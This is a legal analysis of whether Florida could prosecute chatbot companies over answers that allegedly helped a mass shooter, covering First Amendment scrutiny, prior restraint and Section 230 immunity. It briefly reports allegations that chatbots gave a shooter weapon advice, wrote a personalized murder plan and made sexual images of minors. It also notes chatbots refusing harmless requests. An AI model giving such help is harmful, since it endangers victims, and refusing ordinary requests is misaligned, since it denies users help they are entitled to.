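A law that regulates speech based on its content does not always face strict scrutiny. Texas requires a website to verify its visitors' ages if more than a third of its material is sexual and harmful to minors. Strict scrutiny seemed likely because adults have a right to see most of this material. But the Supreme Court applied a less strict test than it had used in 2004 for a federal law with a similar purpose, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025).

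In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-verification law on 27 June 2025. The vote was six to three, with Justice Kagan writing the dissent, according to SCOTUSblog. Justice Thomas applied intermediate scrutiny because the law "only incidentally burdens the protected speech of adults", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*. He reasoned that a state's power to keep minors away from material that is obscene for them includes asking everyone for proof of age. FIRE's *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content* criticises the decision as a break with the Court's earlier rulings.

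Tech Policy Press reports that the trial judge found "more effective and less restrictive" ways of protecting children. That finding would normally defeat a law under strict scrutiny, but the milder test applied in this case, intermediate scrutiny, does not require the least restrictive means.

Florida could try the same argument, that criminals have no right to get help with their crimes and so any burden on other users is incidental. But a hunter in Florida has no way to prove that his question to a chatbot isn't part of planning a crime, whereas an adult in Texas can get access by showing a document with his age. The decision would help Florida far more if the state restricted children's access to chatbots.

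A court that treats a chatbot's answers as speech would therefore probably apply strict scrutiny when Florida prosecutes a company over those answers.

### The plan under strict scrutiny

The state must first show a compelling interest. Preventing murder is one, but a court would also want evidence that the law addresses a real problem. In *Brown*, which concerned California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, the Supreme Court found that the state's studies showed at best a correlation between the games and aggression. Florida has better evidence, because it can connect particular conversations with particular killings. It would still have to answer the objection that the killers could have acted without a chatbot. Its interest would also be weaker for minor crimes, and nobody has reported that the plan is limited to violence.

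Courts would also consider how well the law fits that interest. It covers too little if a criminal can get the same information elsewhere. Ikner could have asked a search engine when the student union was busy, and as far as anyone has reported, the plan would not apply to search results. In *Brown*, the Court treated gaps of this kind as a sign that a state may simply dislike a particular speaker. Florida can reply that a chatbot tailors its advice to the user's gun and timetable. It can add that a state need not address a whole problem at once, as the Court said in 2015 when it let Florida bar judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign money.

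The law also covers too much if, like the ordinance in *Smith*, it deters lawful speech. Suppose an answer earns a company a tenth of a cent and carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 million fine. The expected fine is $1, a thousand times what the company would lose by refusing to answer. The company might therefore stop telling a woman with a violent ex-husband how to load a pistol, a parent how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler, or a crime writer how long a poison stays detectable. Asking about the user's purpose would not help much, because a poisoner can say that he is writing a novel.

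Florida can answer that companies already refuse some questions and that competition pushes them to stay useful. Both points are true, but even without the threat of prosecution, older chatbots sometimes refused harmless requests, such as explaining how to "kill" a frozen computer program.

Finally, Florida would have to prove that less restrictive measures would not work about as well. The Supreme Court observed in 2001, in a case about an illegally recorded phone call, that the usual way to deter a crime is to punish the person who commits it. Florida is already seeking the death penalty for Ikner. But the threat of execution may not deter an attacker who expects to die, so a judge might accept that the state needs to do more than punish attackers.

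Florida would find it harder to explain why a narrower chatbot law would not be enough. The state could limit the offence to violent felonies, or punish a company only if it knew that a particular user was planning a crime. It could also require companies to report threats that their staff have seen.

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) shows that a narrow law can pass a demanding test. The Court upheld a federal ban on giving terrorist groups "material support", even as applied to people who wanted to teach those groups to resolve disputes peacefully. The government did not have to prove that the people giving support intended to further terrorism. But the ban covered only help given to, or coordinated with, officially listed groups, and only if the helper knew about the listing or the group's terrorism. People could still speak in the groups' defense independently.

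Florida could rely on *Holder* to defend a law against knowingly advising a user who has revealed a violent plan. The case gives much less support to the recklessness version, under which a company could be guilty without knowing anything about the user. The law in *Holder* covered groups on an official list of terrorist organizations, and chatbot companies have no similar list of users who will commit murder. The justices also deferred to the government on national security and foreign affairs, which they would have no reason to do for a state crime.

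### "Participates in a crime"

A criminal law can also be invalid because it is too vague. It must tell ordinary people what it forbids and give police and prosecutors some standard to follow. In 1972 the Supreme Court struck down a vagrancy ordinance in Jacksonville, Florida, that criminalized being "rogues and vagabonds" or strolling about without a lawful purpose. The ordinance let officers arrest almost anyone they disliked. Courts are stricter when a vague law covers speech, because people who cannot tell what they can legally say will keep quiet.

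Legislators could easily adopt the phrase "participates in a crime" from CBS News's description of the plan. People participate in a crime by joining in, usually knowingly, but it is much less clear what the word means for a computer program. Suppose a chatbot corrects the grammar of an email in which a fraudster asks a pensioner for her bank details. Perhaps the chatbot participated, because the email was the means of the fraud, or perhaps it did no more than a spellchecker does. The answer is even less clear if the fraudster merely got the idea from something the chatbot told him a year earlier.

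WFTV's report uses the word "facilitate", which also leaves unclear how much help is enough. A company would also want to know whether someone must first be convicted of the underlying crime.

Florida could respond that federal racketeering law also uses the word "participate" and that courts have given it a workable meaning. Requiring a mental state would also help, because a company that meant to assist a fraud would struggle to argue that it lacked fair warning. The no-fault version has no such requirement, so it is the most exposed to a vagueness challenge. Legislators could solve much of the problem by defining the term, for example by stating that a system participates when it carries out a transaction or writes working code that someone uses to commit a listed felony.

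A clear law can still be *overbroad*, which means that it punishes too much protected speech compared with what it may validly punish. For example, a ban on all chatbot answers about firearms would be clear but overbroad. A defendant can challenge a law as overbroad because of its effect on other people, even if the state could validly punish what he did. The defendant in *Hansen*, who ran an adoption scam, made this argument and lost because the Court read the statute narrowly.

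A federal court has less freedom to save a Florida statute by reading it narrowly. Only Florida's own courts can settle what a Florida law means, though the Eleventh Circuit can ask the Florida Supreme Court to interpret it. Until the meaning was settled, companies would have to plan for the broad reading.

### Challenging the whole law

These objections are easier to make against one prosecution than against a statute as a whole. To win a facial challenge on free-speech grounds, a challenger must show that "a substantial number" of the law's applications are unconstitutional, judged against its legitimate ones. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court said judges must work out everything the law covers, decide which applications violate the First Amendment, and weigh those against the rest. The parties had argued mainly about services like Facebook's news feed, and had said little about whether the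 laws also applied to direct messages or online payments.

Florida's chatbot law would have some plainly valid uses, such as prosecuting the maker of a program designed to steal money. Mark Glass, head of the Florida Department of Law Enforcement, raised another at the September press conference, saying that legislation might be needed against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, CBS News reported. A company that argued only about factual answers would therefore probably lose a facial challenge, however good that argument was.

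The Eleventh Circuit enforced this rule on 15 October 2026 in a case about Georgia's law on minors' social media accounts. NetChoice had named some of the websites the law covered but had not provided even a full list of its own affected members. "We've learned the facial-challenge lesson the hard way," Judge Kevin Newsom wrote in the opinion, quoted in Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). In *Moody*, the Supreme Court had set aside his court's earlier decision against Florida's platform law. NetChoice also lost on vagueness because it had never made that claim; the trial judge had raised it on his own.

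Florida's platform law shows how long the comparison can take. Masnick and Barthold report in *sb 7072* that, five years after the first ruling against the law, the trial judge has refused to decide the case for either side without a trial. According to their headline, he called the law "literally impossible" to obey.

Chiles avoided this problem by challenging Colorado's law only as applied to her own talk therapy and accepting that it had other valid uses. She sued before the state had enforced the law against her. An AI company could likewise ask for a ruling only on factual answers to users whose plans nobody at the company knows. Florida could still use its law against chatbots built for fraud, but that would have little effect on OpenAI. A company's case would be harder because it would be asking about answers its model has not yet produced, whereas Chiles could tell the judge what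 she wanted to say to clients.

### HB 3 and the Eleventh Circuit

The litigation over HB 3, Florida's 2024 social media law for minors, suggests that companies may not win easily in the Eleventh Circuit. HB 3 bars children under 14 from having accounts on certain platforms and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. It applies to platforms that children use heavily and that combine algorithms with features such as infinite scroll or autoplay.

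NetChoice and another trade association sued, and Judge Mark Walker blocked the law in June 2025. That November, a divided panel let Florida enforce it during the appeal, as WUSF (2025) reported. In *NetChoice v. Uthmeier*, Judge Elizabeth Branch (2025) called the statute a "targeted law" about features that legislators considered addictive.

On 14 October 2026 a different panel unanimously overturned Walker's injunction. The judges said HB 3 was probably content-neutral and would probably survive review because it did not burden substantially more speech than necessary to protect minors from social media addiction (Buchanan, 2026, *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law*). Florida can therefore enforce the law while the case returns to the federal court in Tallahassee.

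Newsom, who also wrote this opinion, said that HB 3 applies "wholly without regard to the topics discussed or the ideas or messages conveyed" (quoted in The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media*, 2026) and that it was as likely to affect Truth Social as Instagram. Florida could make a similar argument about its chatbot plan, since it would treat Grok and ChatGPT alike. But a chatbot company's guilt for an answer would depend on what the answer said, whereas infinite scroll works the same way whatever the posts are about.

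The ruling therefore helps Florida defend rules on chatbot features and children's access more than a crime based on a chatbot's answers. The same court struck down local bans on talk therapy in 2020, and Gorsuch quoted that decision with approval in *Chiles*. Its judges seem willing to uphold technology laws that apply regardless of content, but not to let a state regulate speech by calling it conduct.

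On the same day, the Eleventh Circuit sent Florida's separate HB 3 enforcement case against Snap back to state court, The Straits Times reported. That ruling gives companies another reason to sue before Florida charges them.

### Fines, monitoring and suspension

Even if Florida can convict a company, some of the penalties Uthmeier wants raise a further problem. A fine is the simplest penalty because, if the First Amendment allows the state to punish what the company did, it generally allows a fine too, though the Constitution separately bans excessive fines. Restitution to victims is similar.

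A court-appointed monitor could be harmless or very intrusive, depending on the job. Auditing safety tests would resemble the work of monitors that courts often impose on companies convicted of fraud, but a monitor who had to approve the model's answers on certain subjects before users saw them would be acting as a censor.

Suspension is the hardest penalty to defend, because it would stop a chatbot from answering anyone in Florida. The companies would call this a *prior restraint*, an order that forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional.

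The classic case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Jay Near's newspaper had accused Minneapolis officials of tolerating gangsters. A state law treated "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers as a public nuisance, and a judge used it to bar Near from publishing one. The Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four. Officials could sue Near for libel over what he had already printed, but they could not suppress future issues because of past ones. A company suspended over some of its chatbot's answers would make the same argument, and its case would be stronger in one respect, because the suspension would also block answers on unrelated, harmless subjects.

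Florida would rely on *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). After an undercover deputy saw prostitution at an adult bookstore in New York State, the authorities sought to close the building for a year. The Supreme Court saw no First Amendment problem, because prostitution has nothing to do with selling books and the owner could sell the same books somewhere else. But the Court distinguished cases in which expressive conduct had led to the penalty. *Arcara* would therefore help Florida if the state suspended an AI agent for stealing money, but would help much less if the offence consisted of ChatGPT's answers. Unlike the bookstore's owner, OpenAI also could not keep serving its Florida users from another address, because the suspension would apply to the whole state.

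*Alexander v. United States* (1993) is closer, since the offence was about content. A jury convicted Ferris Alexander, who owned a chain of adult bookstores and theatres, of racketeering based on the sale of seven obscene items. The government took his businesses and almost $9 million. The Court held that this was a punishment for past crimes and not a prior restraint, even though the government also took many books and films that nobody had found obscene. Florida can argue that suspension after a criminal trial is likewise a punishment. But Chief Justice William Rehnquist's reason was that Alexander could open another bookstore the next day, provided he did not use the forfeited assets. A suspended company, however, could not reopen its chatbot in Florida until the state allowed it, and Rehnquist described court orders that forbid future speech as classic prior restraints.

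If a chatbot's answers are speech, a suspension imposed because of them would probably be a prior restraint. Florida's case would be even weaker if prosecutors could get the suspension before a conviction. In 1989 the Supreme Court refused to let Indiana seize a bookstore's stock before trial merely on probable cause to believe the owner had broken the state's racketeering law.

Florida has one recent precedent for shutting down a service that many people use to speak. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a federal law that would ban TikTok, which had about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The justices accepted the government's concern about China collecting Americans' data, which was unrelated to what anyone said on the app. Florida could not claim that a suspension based on a chatbot's answers about guns was unrelated to what the chatbot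 said.

Users would have their own objection to a suspension. In 2017 the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that barred registered sex offenders from social media, because it cut them off from too much lawful speech. A suspension in Florida would cut off people who had committed no crime. A judge could avoid this by ordering the company to fix the failure that led to the conviction and fining it again if it did not.

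## Section 230 and state criminal law

Section 230, a federal statute that lawyers mostly use to defend civil suits, might also bar Florida from prosecuting a company. If it does, the company would not need any of these constitutional arguments. The statute's paragraph headed "No effect on criminal law" exempts federal prosecutions but does not mention state crimes. The US Supreme Court has never decided whether Section 230 blocks state prosecutions, though several lower courts have held that it does.

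### The immunity and its exceptions

Congress passed Section 230 after two courts in New York had reached different results in online libel cases. CompuServe carried news publications without reviewing them, and in 1991 a federal judge compared it to a library, which is liable only if it knows or has reason to know of a libel. In 1995 a state judge held Prodigy to the stricter standard for publishers, largely because it screened its bulletin boards. A company that tried to remove offensive posts therefore took a bigger legal risk than one that did nothing.

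Section 230(c)(1) removes that risk by forbidding courts to treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Courts divide the immunity into three elements, based on the wording in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. A defendant is immune if:

1. It provides or uses an "interactive computer service", which includes any service that gives multiple users access to a computer server.
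2. The claim or charge treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information.
3. The information came from "another information content provider".

OpenAI would easily satisfy the first element of Section 230 immunity, that it provides an interactive computer service. In a prosecution over a chatbot's answer, it could probably satisfy the second, that the charge treats it as the publisher or speaker, because the charge would punish it for supplying the words. The third, that someone else provided the information, is much less certain because OpenAI's own model writes the answer.

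Section 230's paragraph on criminal law, (e)(1), preserves federal statutes on obscenity and the sexual exploitation of children, along with "any other Federal criminal statute". A separate paragraph, (e)(3), covers state law. It allows states to enforce laws consistent with Section 230, but "no liability may be imposed" under inconsistent ones. That phrase is not limited to civil liability, and a criminal conviction is a form of liability.

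Suppose a chatbot gives bomb-making instructions to a user, and the company knows that he is planning an attack. Federal prosecutors could charge the company under the federal bomb-making law, whether or not Section 230 covers chatbots. If Florida copied that law word for word and brought the same charge, the company could claim immunity under Section 230. Congress may have treated state charges differently to spare online services from fifty different sets of criminal rules.

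Courts have not expanded the federal exception. In 2016 the federal appeals court in Boston refused to let trafficking victims use it for a civil suit, even though Congress had made the underlying conduct a federal crime, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2016) explained.

### Backpage and the state felonies

Most of the law on Section 230 and state crimes comes from disputes over Backpage, a classified advertising site with a section for adult services. In 2012 Washington State made it a felony to knowingly publish an advertisement that offered sex for money and included a picture or description of a minor. A publisher that did not know the person's age had a defence only if it could show that it had tried to check, for example by asking for a driver's licence.

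Backpage's users had posted more than 3.8 million advertisements that April. The company sued before the law took effect, and the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that keeps copies of web pages, joined the case. In *Backpage.com, LLC v. McKenna* (2012), federal judge Ricardo Martinez found that Section 230 probably preempted the law, so he blocked it while the suit continued.

One reason was that Washington's law punished websites for advertisements their users had written. Another was that it punished "knowing" publication, so a site that never looked at its advertisements would be safer than one that screened them. Congress had passed Section 230 to remove that incentive not to screen. This matters for Florida because requiring knowledge makes a speech crime easier to defend under the First Amendment, but it did not help Washington under Section 230.

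The state argued that Section 230 applied only to civil cases. Martinez disagreed, because Section 230's exception for criminal law mentions only federal statutes, while its exception for communications privacy, (e)(4), preserves a federal act and "any similar State law". Martinez reasoned that Congress knew how to exempt state law and had not done so for crimes. A federal judge in Pennsylvania had reached the same conclusion in 2006.

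Florida could reply that a 1996 congressional report described the section as protection from "civil liability". But that passage was about services that restrict access to objectionable material. A separate provision, (c)(2), covers those restrictions under the heading "Civil liability", while the immunity in (c)(1) has no such heading. Martinez's comparison seems to me the stronger textual argument.

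Washington also pointed out that its law resembled a federal statute on sex trafficking, which Section 230 does not affect. Martinez thought the resemblance was not enough, because the federal statute was about conduct and the state's was about publishing. The state also could not save the law by showing that it had valid uses offline, such as against printed advertisements. Florida would have a better version of this argument, because its plan would also cover AI agents that steal money. A court might therefore block only the prosecutions that conflict with Section 230 and leave the rest of the law in place.

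Backpage defeated a similar law in Tennessee, according to MediaPost's *Attorneys General Want To Prosecute Web Companies*, and a federal judge in New Jersey blocked another in 2013. These are trial court decisions from other states, so Florida's judges do not have to follow them.

### The 2013 request and the California prosecutions

In July 2013, 47 state attorneys general asked Congress to add the words "or State" to Section 230's exception for federal crimes. The news site StateScoop reported that the change would let states charge websites as accessories, accomplices or facilitators when users broke state criminal law. Uthmeier is relying on much the same theories against OpenAI.

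The request shows that most state attorneys general saw Section 230 as a serious obstacle, though it doesn't prove they were right about the law. Kamala Harris, who had joined the letter as California's attorney general, tested the law in 2016. Her office charged Backpage's chief executive, Carl Ferrer, with pimping, and charged him, Michael Lacey and James Larkin with conspiracy.

Judge Michael Bowman (2016), in *Court's Final Ruling on Demurrer*, dismissed the whole case that December. California had argued that it was prosecuting the men for their own misconduct. Bowman replied that if taking money for advertisements and reposting them on other sites was illegal, it was only because of what the advertisements said, and users had written them. He also held that Section 230 bars a prosecution from the start, so a defendant can raise it before trial. If a Florida court agreed with Bowman,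 OpenAI could avoid a trial.

Harris's office filed a new complaint the same month instead of appealing. It added money laundering charges, and the case went to a different judge, Lawrence Brown. On 23 August 2017, in *People v Ferrer*, Brown dismissed 15 of the 40 counts and allowed the other 25. He threw out all the pimping charges and two laundering counts that depended on prostitution. The prosecutors had alleged that the defendants knew what the advertisements were for and had designed the business to profit from them. Brown held that even knowledge would not remove the immunity, and that the prosecutors had confused "moral obligations with legal ones".

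The surviving counts were about fraud. American Express had said it would stop processing Backpage's payments, and the defendants had allegedly used shell companies to disguise where the charges came from. If so, the defendants had themselves deceived the payment companies, regardless of what users had posted. Florida's civil claims that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety similarly depend on the company's own statements. A charge that ChatGPT's answers helped a killer is closer to the pimping counts, unless the law treats those answers as OpenAI's own.

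Goldman (2017) argued in *Backpage Executives Must Face Money Laundering Charges Despite Section 230* that the surviving charges might be enough to bring Backpage down without any change to Section 230. Events partly supported him, although Congress had already changed the law by the time federal authorities seized the site in April 2018. California Attorney General Xavier Becerra announced that Ferrer had agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and three counts of money laundering.

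### What FOSTA allows

The National Association of Attorneys General (2017) had renewed the states' request a week before the second ruling in Ferrer's case. Congress responded with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA, which the president signed on 11 April 2018. It added a new exception, section 230(e)(5), that allows two kinds of state prosecution:

- The conduct would violate the federal law against trafficking children for sex, or adults by force, fraud or coercion.
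- The conduct would violate a new federal law against running a website to promote or facilitate prostitution, and promoting prostitution is illegal in the place the defendant targeted.

FOSTA also allows some civil suits by trafficking victims. It does not mention murder, fraud or drug dealing. A state could use it against a chatbot company that knowingly took part in sex trafficking, but not over the FSU shooting.

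Congress would have had little reason to permit these two kinds of case if states had always been free to prosecute online services. It also received a request for an exception covering every state crime, but passed a much narrower one. As of May 2026, the general exception in the U.S. Code's *Title 47, Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs* still covered only federal crimes.

This inference is limited because what Congress did in 2018 is imperfect evidence of what an earlier Congress meant in 1996. In FOSTA, Congress declared that Section 230 "was never intended" to protect websites that unlawfully promote prostitution, and it called the change a "clarification". Congress added that FOSTA does not bar any state prosecution that Section 230 had not already barred. Florida can therefore argue that it lost no power to prosecute in 2018, but it would still have to explain why the 1996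 exception covers "Federal" crimes and leaves out state ones.

### *Doe v. America Online*

A Florida trial judge would also have to consider a precedent from the state's supreme court. A mother alleged that in 1994 Richard Lee Russell had lured her 11-year-old son into sexual activity, filmed it and used America Online's chat rooms to market the recordings. She said that AOL had received complaints about Russell but had neither warned him nor suspended his account. She sued AOL for negligence, arguing in part that it had violated Florida's criminal law on computer pornography.

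The court ruled for AOL by four votes to three. In *Jane Doe v. America Online, Inc*, Chief Justice Charles Wells (2001) adopted the reasoning of *Zeran v. America Online*, a 1997 federal appeals decision. Under *Zeran*, a company that distributes someone else's material counts as a publisher even after it learns what the material is. Wells concluded that Section 230 barred the mother's suit.

Florida's prosecutors would stress that this was a civil negligence case. An opinion in the Florida District Court of Appeal's *John Doe v. Soothe, Inc* (2024) italicized the words "based upon alleged negligence" when quoting the decision, which suggests that the decision's reach is open to argument. But the mother's claim rested partly on a criminal statute. It would be strange if Section 230 stopped her from collecting damages for AOL's alleged violation of that statute but let the state convict AOL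 of the same violation. Wells also relied on Section 230's paragraph about inconsistent state laws, which rules out "liability" of any kind.

Justice Fred Lewis argued in dissent that Congress had meant to overturn only the Prodigy decision, which punished a company for screening posts. He believed Congress had kept the CompuServe rule, under which a distributor could be liable for material it knew about. Lewis pointed out that the statute protects a service from being treated as a "publisher or speaker" and does not mention distributors. He feared that the majority's reading would protect online services as "silent partners in criminal enterprises for profit".

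Justice Clarence Thomas made an argument similar to Lewis's in 2020, when the US Supreme Court declined to hear a Section 230 case. None of the seven justices who decided *Doe* is still on Florida's court. If their successors adopted Lewis's view, Florida could prosecute a company that ignored a warning about a particular user, as AOL allegedly did. Without such a warning about Ikner, the state would have to argue that his questions gave OpenAI reason to know.

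Florida therefore cannot avoid Section 230 by making the penalty criminal, and changing the mental state is unlikely to help much. Its way around the immunity is to contest the third element, which requires that someone else provided the information. Kevin Bollaert, who ran a "revenge porn" website in California, lost on that point. He required users who posted nude photographs of other people to add the victims' names, locations and Facebook links. A California appeals court upheld his state convictions in 2016, partly because he had helped to create the illegal content. Florida would have to argue that OpenAI similarly helped to create ChatGPT's answers.

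## Whether Section 230 covers text a chatbot writes

Bollaert helped his users create illegal posts, whereas ChatGPT writes its answers itself. That is a problem for OpenAI, because the immunity covers only information that someone else provided. Since responsibility "in part" is enough to make a company an information content provider, Florida would only have to show that OpenAI helped write an answer.

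### Who creates an answer

According to Joshi's complaint, ChatGPT told Ikner that his Glock was quick to use under stress. Ikner did not write that answer, and nobody has identified another person who did. OpenAI trained the model that composed it and decided which questions about guns the model should refuse. On this view, OpenAI is at least partly responsible for creating the answer, so Section 230 immunity does not apply.

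A court could avoid that conclusion by treating the chatbot as the other provider and OpenAI as its host. Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2026) raises this possibility in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* but notes Volokh's objection that immunity for an AI's libels would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". The statute's wording also counts against this reading, because a provider must be a "person or entity" and a computer program is probably neither.

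A better argument for immunity is that the information comes from users' prompts and from the people who wrote the training text. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, make the point about prompts when discussing AI tools for advertisers. They reason that the output depends on what the user enters, and that the tool works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. OpenAI could make the same argument about ChatGPT, which presumably answered Ikner much as it would have answered a hunter.

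But treating every customer alike does not make the customers the authors. A ghostwriting firm that accepted every commission would still have written its clients' speeches. Users also usually request information in their prompts rather than supply it.

One argument for immunity is that a chatbot only remixes what other people have written. The Daily Journal argues that this defense should fail whenever a plaintiff can prove that a false statement did not exist until the chatbot produced it. It also cites Volokh's observation that human speech rearranges words people have already encountered. If rearranging words were enough for immunity, a company could claim it for its own press releases.

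The companies have a more useful precedent in a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington. Locksmiths complained that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo had filled their online maps with scam competitors, turning false locations supplied by the scammers into pins. The court held that the pins were still the scammers' information because a neutral algorithm had merely put it into another form. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT likewise turns public facts into sentences. That is plausible when the sentences add nothing to the facts. But ChatGPT can also apply a fact about shotguns to the user's own shotgun, which adds more than a pin does to the location a scammer has claimed.

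### Justice Gorsuch, the statute's authors and the scholars

A Supreme Court justice touched on this question in *Gonzalez v. Google*, in which the family of a student whom ISIS gunmen killed in Paris in 2015 sued over YouTube's recommendations of ISIS videos. At oral argument in February 2023, Justice Gorsuch said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, that this goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and that it "is not protected" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023).

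Gorsuch was setting up a question about YouTube, and his next words were "let's assume that's right", so the remark can't be taken as his settled opinion. The Court then disposed of the case without interpreting Section 230. But Gorsuch also suggested that the lower courts' approach to neutral tools might be wrong because even a neutral algorithm can generate its own content, which directly answers the Katten lawyers' argument.

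Gorsuch took his list of verbs from Section 230, which extends its protection to providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". A company whose chatbot summarises web pages can rely on the word "digest", but it is harder to apply any of these verbs to a plan that no web page contains.

In 2023, Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230, both opposed extending its protection to chatbots, the Brown Political Review reports. It quotes Cox telling The Washington Post that when ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense". Their statements, made 27 years later, are weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1996. But Cox relied on the statute's text, which protects a company only if it did not contribute to creating the content.

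Jess Miers was one of the best-known defenders of Section 230 protection for chatbots. In 2023, when she worked for a technology industry group, she argued that the law should cover ChatGPT because its output depends on what users ask. Lawfare invited her to debate Matt Perault, who had argued the opposite. Now a law professor, she has told Brown that chatbot companies at least partly create the output and therefore fall outside the statute. She would prefer a new immunity written for AI, partly because she finds it hard to justify punishing a company when a user deliberately bypassed its reasonable safeguards.

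Goldman has suggested that the law might treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators". That description fits many conversations, but it would not give OpenAI immunity, because Section 230 treats a company that creates information "in part" as a provider of it.

### *Roommates.com* and material contribution

To decide whether a website helped create its users' content, most courts now use a test from a case about Roommate.com, a site for finding roommates with about 150,000 active listings. The site required subscribers to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would be living in the home, and to pick preferences about other people from menus. It then used the answers to decide which listings each subscriber could see. Two fair housing groups sued under federal and California law.

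Chief Judge Alex Kozinski wrote for eight of the eleven Ninth Circuit judges who heard *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008). He held that a website develops unlawful content only if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct". Improving or organising content is not enough, because nearly everything a website does would then count as development.

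Roommate had no immunity for writing the questions, requiring people to answer them and using the answers to filter listings. It did have immunity for the comments in a box headed "Additional Comments", where subscribers could write what they liked and some expressed racial preferences. The site published those comments as written and had not asked for anything discriminatory.

The company also argued that each subscriber took the last step before a profile appeared. Kozinski replied that a projectionist may press the last button before a film starts, but that does not make him the film's sole producer. The same reply would apply if OpenAI argued that nothing appears on the screen until the user enters a prompt.

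Some of his reasoning favours the companies. He wrote that courts should resolve close cases in favour of immunity, to spare websites "death by ten thousand duck-bites". In dissent, Judge Margaret McKeown objected that the majority had given websites "no bright lines". Both points are relevant to chatbots, which will produce many close cases.

Losing immunity also did not make Roommate liable. In 2012 the same court ruled for the company, holding that the housing laws do not cover the choice of a roommate. If a chatbot company had no immunity, Florida would still have to prove that the company committed the crime and overcome the First Amendment.

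### Four kinds of answer

The test does not bind Florida's courts, but they would probably use it, and it gives different results for different answers.

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT how to convert a rifle to automatic fire, and it finds a web page and quotes it word for word. OpenAI would probably be immune, because the page's author supplied everything that could make the answer illegal. Similarly, Kozinski said that a search engine does not contribute to discrimination when someone types "white roommate" into it. There might be an exception for a private document that leaked into the training data, because Kozinski thought an editor could lose immunity for material that its author had not offered for publication online.

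If ChatGPT accurately condenses three pages from search results, the pages' authors are still the source of any illegality, and the statute's reference to software that digests content helps the company. The company's position is weaker if the summary is inaccurate. A court in Munich ordered Google to stop its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, from linking two publishers to scams. The AI had confused them with other companies and drawn connections that none of the linked sources made, according to Techdirt's posts on liability. The court classed the summary as Google's own content. It was not applying Section 230, but an American judge could easily find a material contribution on those facts.

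An accurate summary can still add something to its sources. Five pages might each describe one harmless step, and the chatbot might put the steps in the order a burglar needs. Kozinski's preference for immunity in close cases would matter most here. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, considers a related problem on the social network X, where users ask the company's chatbot, Grok, to verify viral posts. X can usually claim immunity for a false post, but Grok's verdict on the post is a new statement.

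Immunity is easiest to deny when a chatbot writes a plan tailored to the user. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports on a lawsuit against OpenAI alleging that ChatGPT wrote a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" to help her murder her husband and get away with it. If that is true, the plan made the conversation dangerous, and the model composed it. The woman's request would make her responsible too, but Section 230 allows the same content to have more than one provider.

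**Edits to a user's material.** Kozinski wrote that an editor who corrects spelling or shortens a message keeps his immunity, but one who removes the word "not" from "[Name] did not steal the artwork" does not. If ChatGPT only corrects the grammar in a fraudster's email, OpenAI should therefore be immune. If it adds a false warning that the bank will close the pensioner's account by midnight, it has contributed to the fraud. The same distinction could decide a suit by three Tennessee teenagers, who allege that Grok turned photographs of them into sexual abuse material. Someone else provided the photographs, but the alleged illegality comes from Grok's changes to them. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors* (Miller, 2026) describes the suit as a possible test of Section 230.

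The FSU answers fall somewhere between a summary and a tailored plan. An answer about when the student union is busy may only restate a public page, and OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT gave facts from public sources is more useful under Section 230 than it was as a defence to aiding and abetting. The answers about Ikner's own guns, which ChatGPT allegedly identified from his photographs, are less like information another person provided. A judge could find immunity for some answers and not for others in the same conversation.

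### Rulings on generative AI

Courts have so far decided mostly related questions. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) described the application of Section 230 to generative AI output as an issue of first impression, meaning no court had yet resolved it. Coverage since then has not reported a ruling on whether Section 230 protects a chatbot company from liability for its chatbot's answers.

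The closest decision is *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, from March 2026. Victims of a fraud involving Chinese penny stocks sued Meta over advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the swindlers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates additional text and images from an advertiser's message. Judge Richard Seeborg, in San Francisco, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the false statements without inspiration from the swindlers, "but that language is still the creation of Meta" (quoted in Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, 2026).

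If that reasoning is right, ChatGPT's answers should also fall outside the immunity, because a user's prompt typically supplies less of the final text than an advertiser's message does. But Seeborg assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges. On the same day, he dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth*, whose plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had promoted similar advertisements. Meta had only distributed the advertisements in that case, which the swindlers had written themselves.

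Florida could also use another passage in *Bouck*. Meta said that software had reviewed the advertisements, so no person had seen how suspicious they looked. Seeborg found this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use software for the review. Prosecutors could make the same argument against a company that leaves its safety checks to a model and then denies knowing what users asked. Goldman criticised the passage as superficial. His criticism has some merit, since Seeborg did not explain when a company counts as knowing what its software has detected.

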